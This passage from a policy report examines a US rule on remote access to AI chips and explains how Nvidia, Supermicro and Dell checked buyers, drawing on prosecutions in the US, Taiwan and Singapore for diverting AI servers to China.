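The new threshold measures the computing power that certain customers receive, while the 10-megawatt threshold measures the size of a site, so the new one is not simply ten times stricter. A 50-megawatt data center that serves only Malaysian banks deserves extra scrutiny under the guidance but does not come under the remote access control. The cloud company in Kuala Lumpur with 2,048 chips is far below 10 megawatts, but it would cross the new threshold by renting 38 percent of its chips to a single Chinese company.

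Better chips allow more computing within the 10-megawatt threshold, but they will not loosen the new threshold in this way, since fewer of them will be needed to reach 12 million TPP. However, TPP measures computing speed, not the total amount of computing done. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year can do far more training than one that rents 800 for a week, but only the second exceeds 12 million TPP.

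### Objections to the new rule

A provider might try to stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites, so the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advised operators with several sites to work out whether BIS would count them together, and to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers. It named the threshold and the method for combining sites' computing power as key subjects for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

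A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. It would have trouble training one large model this way, since the chips must constantly exchange data. Running copies of a finished model at separate sites would be much easier.

The remote access control also depends on what the supplier knows, unlike the headquarters requirement for direct sales. The red flag about cloud users remains important because a supplier that ignores it may be unable to argue that it did not know.

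The exclusion for recommender systems may be hard to enforce. A data center can usually identify its customer more easily than it can tell what the customer is computing, and a company with a real recommender system could use some of the same chips to train a chatbot.

Some of the criticism concerned the rule's origin. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that the agency had not written itself. The announcement came days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticized Commerce for acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers and is under investigation for diversion.

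Lawyers were more concerned about past projects. Morrison Foerster writes that, in the rule, BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. If BIS now treated an ordinary commercial rental from 2024 as a violation, the provider could defend itself by citing the agency's own opinions on cloud computing.

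Existing providers that miss the 90-day deadline will "face future export restrictions", which could mean a penalty for breaking the rule or only the loss of future chip supplies. A provider that applies for a license must also tell BIS about its Chinese customers, without knowing how the agency will judge its past business with them.

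## How Nvidia, Supermicro and Dell responded

Nvidia designs AI chips but leaves much of the selling to others. It supplies chips and boards to companies such as Supermicro and Dell, which build them into servers. Fortune (2025) explains that these companies sell the servers to data center operators either directly or through intermediaries. Each company in this supply chain sees different red flags.

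| Company in the chain | Red flags it can see most easily | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | A sudden rise in orders from one region | The final customer, unless it asks for end-user documents |
| Server maker, such as Supermicro or Dell | The direct buyer's address, website, owners and earlier purchases | Who buys from that buyer |
| Distributor or reseller | The next customer's identity and delivery address | Whether that customer will resell the servers |
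| Data center operator | Whether the customer has leased enough power and space | How many servers the customer has ordered |

It is hard to tell which of the companies' checks resulted from the 2025 guidance, because some predate it and others followed prosecutions or pressure from Washington. When Nvidia and Supermicro commented on the criminal cases, neither mentioned the guidance in the statements that news reports quoted.

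### Nvidia's checks on buyers

In December 2024, before BIS published the red flags, Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell to audit customers in Southeast Asia and verify that those customers still had the servers they had bought, according to a news report cited by Fortune. In 2025, Nvidia said there was no reason to believe that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained export-controlled products from Singapore, The Straits Times reported.

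Prosecutors in Taiwan described Nvidia's current checks on buyers of Supermicro servers with its B300 chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Buyers must be on an Nvidia whitelist, must document the end user and end use for both companies, and may not resell the servers. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies must inspect the site, whereas BIS only called a site visit a best practice.

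The guidance may not have prompted these stricter rules. Prosecutors say the buyer in the Taiwanese case was already on the whitelist when it began planning resales in February 2025, three months before BIS published the guidance.

Nvidia removed more than half of its Asian customers from the whitelist in 2026, according to a July Financial Times report relayed by The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*. Many were "neo-clouds", young companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. They had failed an initial review but could reapply after making changes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* reports that Nvidia sent inspectors and telephoned customers to check whether their businesses were genuine, and attributes the campaign to pressure from Washington. A few weeks earlier, BIS had confirmed that Chinese-owned companies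 abroad needed licenses.

A customer may have failed the review only because it lacked the right documents, not because it was smuggling chips. But the number of failures suggests that, a year after BIS told sellers what to ask, Nvidia and its server makers were supplying many companies they knew little about.

Nvidia's reaction to the November 2026 rule is easier to trace to BIS. One day after the bureau announced the rule, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported that the company was telling customers they could be sued for serving Chinese clients.

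### Location-verification software

Nvidia has also worked on a way to locate chips after they are sold. In early May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) described a plan in Congress to require location checks. By December, Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). In public, the company spoke only of helping data centers monitor the "health, integrity and inventory" of their chips. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia had not formally confirmed that the software could locate chips.

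The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports location checks, describes one method that needs only a software update. A computer at a known location sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond through optical fiber, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 100 kilometers away. If a computer in Kuala Lumpur signaled a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, the reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. The chip's user could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. The center estimates that the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles.

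Nvidia's location verification software would be optional, and customers would install it themselves. A smuggler has no reason to install it unless the seller makes it a condition of sale and treats a missing reply from the software as a red flag. Nvidia planned to start with its Blackwell chips and was still examining options for the older Hopper and Ampere generations, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The H100 and H200 chips in the largest US smuggling case are from the Hopper generation.

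### Supermicro and the $2.5 billion case

Federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges on 19 March 2026 against three people connected with Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three directed a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in court papers, to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the company posed as the end user while large numbers of the servers went on to China without a license, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025, while BIS was preparing and publishing its guidance.

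Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. The claims against Liaw and Chang remain allegations, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro.

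Supermicro cut ties with all three accused men in response to the indictment, and Liaw resigned the day after his arrest. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the court papers and the company's replies, adds that Supermicro appointed an acting chief compliance officer. Its independent directors began investigating the alleged scheme and the wider trade compliance program. Chief executive Charles Liang wrote that he was "deeply saddened and shocked" and that the accused had deceived the company. When reporters asked about Sun's guilty plea, Supermicro referred them to earlier statements that it was not a defendant and that the case had not affected its operations.

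In 2024, a special committee of Supermicro's board investigated a short seller's allegations of export violations and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls. The committee examined sales data and collected emails and documents from 34 people, according to the newsletter Deep Quarry. Prosecutors now allege that the conspiracy began around October 2023 and that the defendants coordinated over encrypted messaging apps. A search of company email would have missed those messages. An analysis in the National Law Review raises the question of whether Supermicro overlooked warning signs or judged its own controls too generously.

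Supermicro may also be the supplier in a second US case. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged attempt to buy chips worth millions of dollars from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. Prosecutors did not name the company, but CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* names Supermicro as the likely one.

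### The eleven red flags in the Supermicro case

BIS published its red flags after much of the alleged $2.5 billion scheme had taken place, so Supermicro did not have the list for the earlier sales. The charges contain enough detail to test three of the eleven red flags.

Two of the red flags concern buying history. Either Company-1 had bought no advanced AI chips before October 2022, or it had bought some and then bought far more. Supermicro could see this in its own sales records. As the orders grew, its compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang took steps to remove the holds and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

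The third red flag is a data center's failure to confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers. Company-1 would have needed a lot of each. Prices in The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) imply that a new Nvidia server sells for a little over $500,000 in the United States. At that price, $2.5 billion buys nearly 5,000 servers, which would draw about 50 megawatts even if each used no more power than an H100 server. According to the indictment, Chang helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data center capacity. Someone who saw only the leases could have considered the red flag resolved. BIS recommends getting a statement directly from the data center's operator, which would have been harder to fake.

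Supermicro also sent auditors to inspect the servers in August 2025, three months after BIS recommended site visits. They went to a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China and the auditors saw non-working replicas. The defendants allegedly used some of the same replicas to mislead a Commerce Department inspector in December. Switching on a random sample of the machines would have revealed that they didn't work.

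The warehouse was itself suspicious, because a company that has spent billions of dollars on servers has little reason to leave thousands of them in storage. BIS did not list this as a red flag, but it warned sellers that its list was incomplete.

The charges include too little about Company-1's address, owners, business or users to tell whether the other eight red flags were present. The one about a Chinese parent company might not have helped, since prosecutors describe the Chinese companies as customers of Company-1, not its owners.

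BIS designed its checks for sellers trying to find out whether a customer is honest, but people inside Supermicro allegedly helped the customer pass them. Supermicro could still be liable, because a company can be held responsible for what a single employee knows. Supermicro says the alleged conduct violated its policies and controls.

In a similar but smaller case, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026, including a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two Supermicro sales managers. The defendants allegedly knew that a data center lacked the power and bandwidth for 130 servers. The Next Web reports that the Nvidia manager and one of the Supermicro employees took colleagues there without telling them that the buyer had never leased enough space. The Nvidia manager then reported the inspection as complete, and Supermicro approved the sale.

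Of the 130 servers, 74 reached China. Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped the other 56, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), Supermicro says its two former employees were arrested because it cooperated with the authorities, and Nvidia promises to help them resolve the allegations.

### Dell and the Singapore prosecution

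Dell is an alleged fraud victim in Singapore's main diversion case. In March 2025, prosecutors valued the alleged offenses at more than $390 million. They accuse two men of making false declarations to Dell and Supermicro about who would use the servers and whether they would be passed on, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*. In April 2026, prosecutors charged a third person, Jenny Lim, with conspiring to mislead Dell into believing that Aperia International would be the end user, as Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* (2026) reports.

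The charges indicate that Dell asked its buyers to name the end user and promise not to transfer the servers to unauthorized parties, much as BIS later recommended for end-user certificates. The buyers allegedly gave Dell false assurances on both points. Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said the servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, and that it was unclear whether they stayed there.

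The false declarations gave Singapore grounds to prosecute because lying to a supplier is an offense under its own law, regardless of US rules on the chips. Shanmugam said that the case began with an anonymous tip and was not directly tied to US export controls. Taiwan's charges of forgery and breach of trust similarly rest on domestic law. An end-user certificate may therefore help convict a smuggler even if it doesn't prevent the smuggling.

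Prosecutors have not accused Dell, Nvidia or Supermicro of wrongdoing, according to The Edge Singapore. It dates the false statements in the case to between November 2023 and February 2025. They all came before the guidance, so the case cannot show whether the guidance led Dell to change its checks.

### How much sellers can be expected to catch

The companies can argue that they cannot track every server after a sale, particularly when buyers and the companies' own staff lie to them. Prosecutors in Taiwan partly support them, saying the defendants were "fully aware" that Nvidia and Supermicro had "rigorous internal control procedures". But a handful of managers allegedly got around those procedures, partly because the people responsible for verifying the order were involved in the scheme.

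Companies also object that heavy controls hurt American sellers. Nvidia called the AI Diffusion Rule "misguided" and praised the government for not previously dictating how companies design and market their products. Strict checks could drive honest customers to foreign rivals. The young cloud companies that Nvidia removed from its whitelist are obvious candidates, but there is little evidence so far of how many have switched. In China, servers with B300 chips sell for around $1 million, close to double the American price, which suggests that buyers there do not consider local chips an equal substitute, though it does not show what a rejected customer in Malaysia would buy.

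Critics doubt that sellers will police themselves. In *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, drew that conclusion from the Supermicro indictment. A seller earns as much from a diverted server as from any other, and a reseller can earn far more. In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors say the head of the buying company made over $21.2 million from 74 servers, or about $286,000 per server.

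These sums explain why individuals might cheat, but they do not prove that the companies chose not to ask questions, and Supermicro's compliance staff did ask them. The indictment better supports the narrower criticism that managers who stood to gain from the sales were able to interfere with the holds and audits meant to check them.

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diversion, also raise concerns. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes $12 billion in chip deals that Megaspeed associate Alice Huang reportedly helped broker with Nvidia. Some of the chips may have gone to China, but the reports do not establish that Nvidia knew of any diversion.
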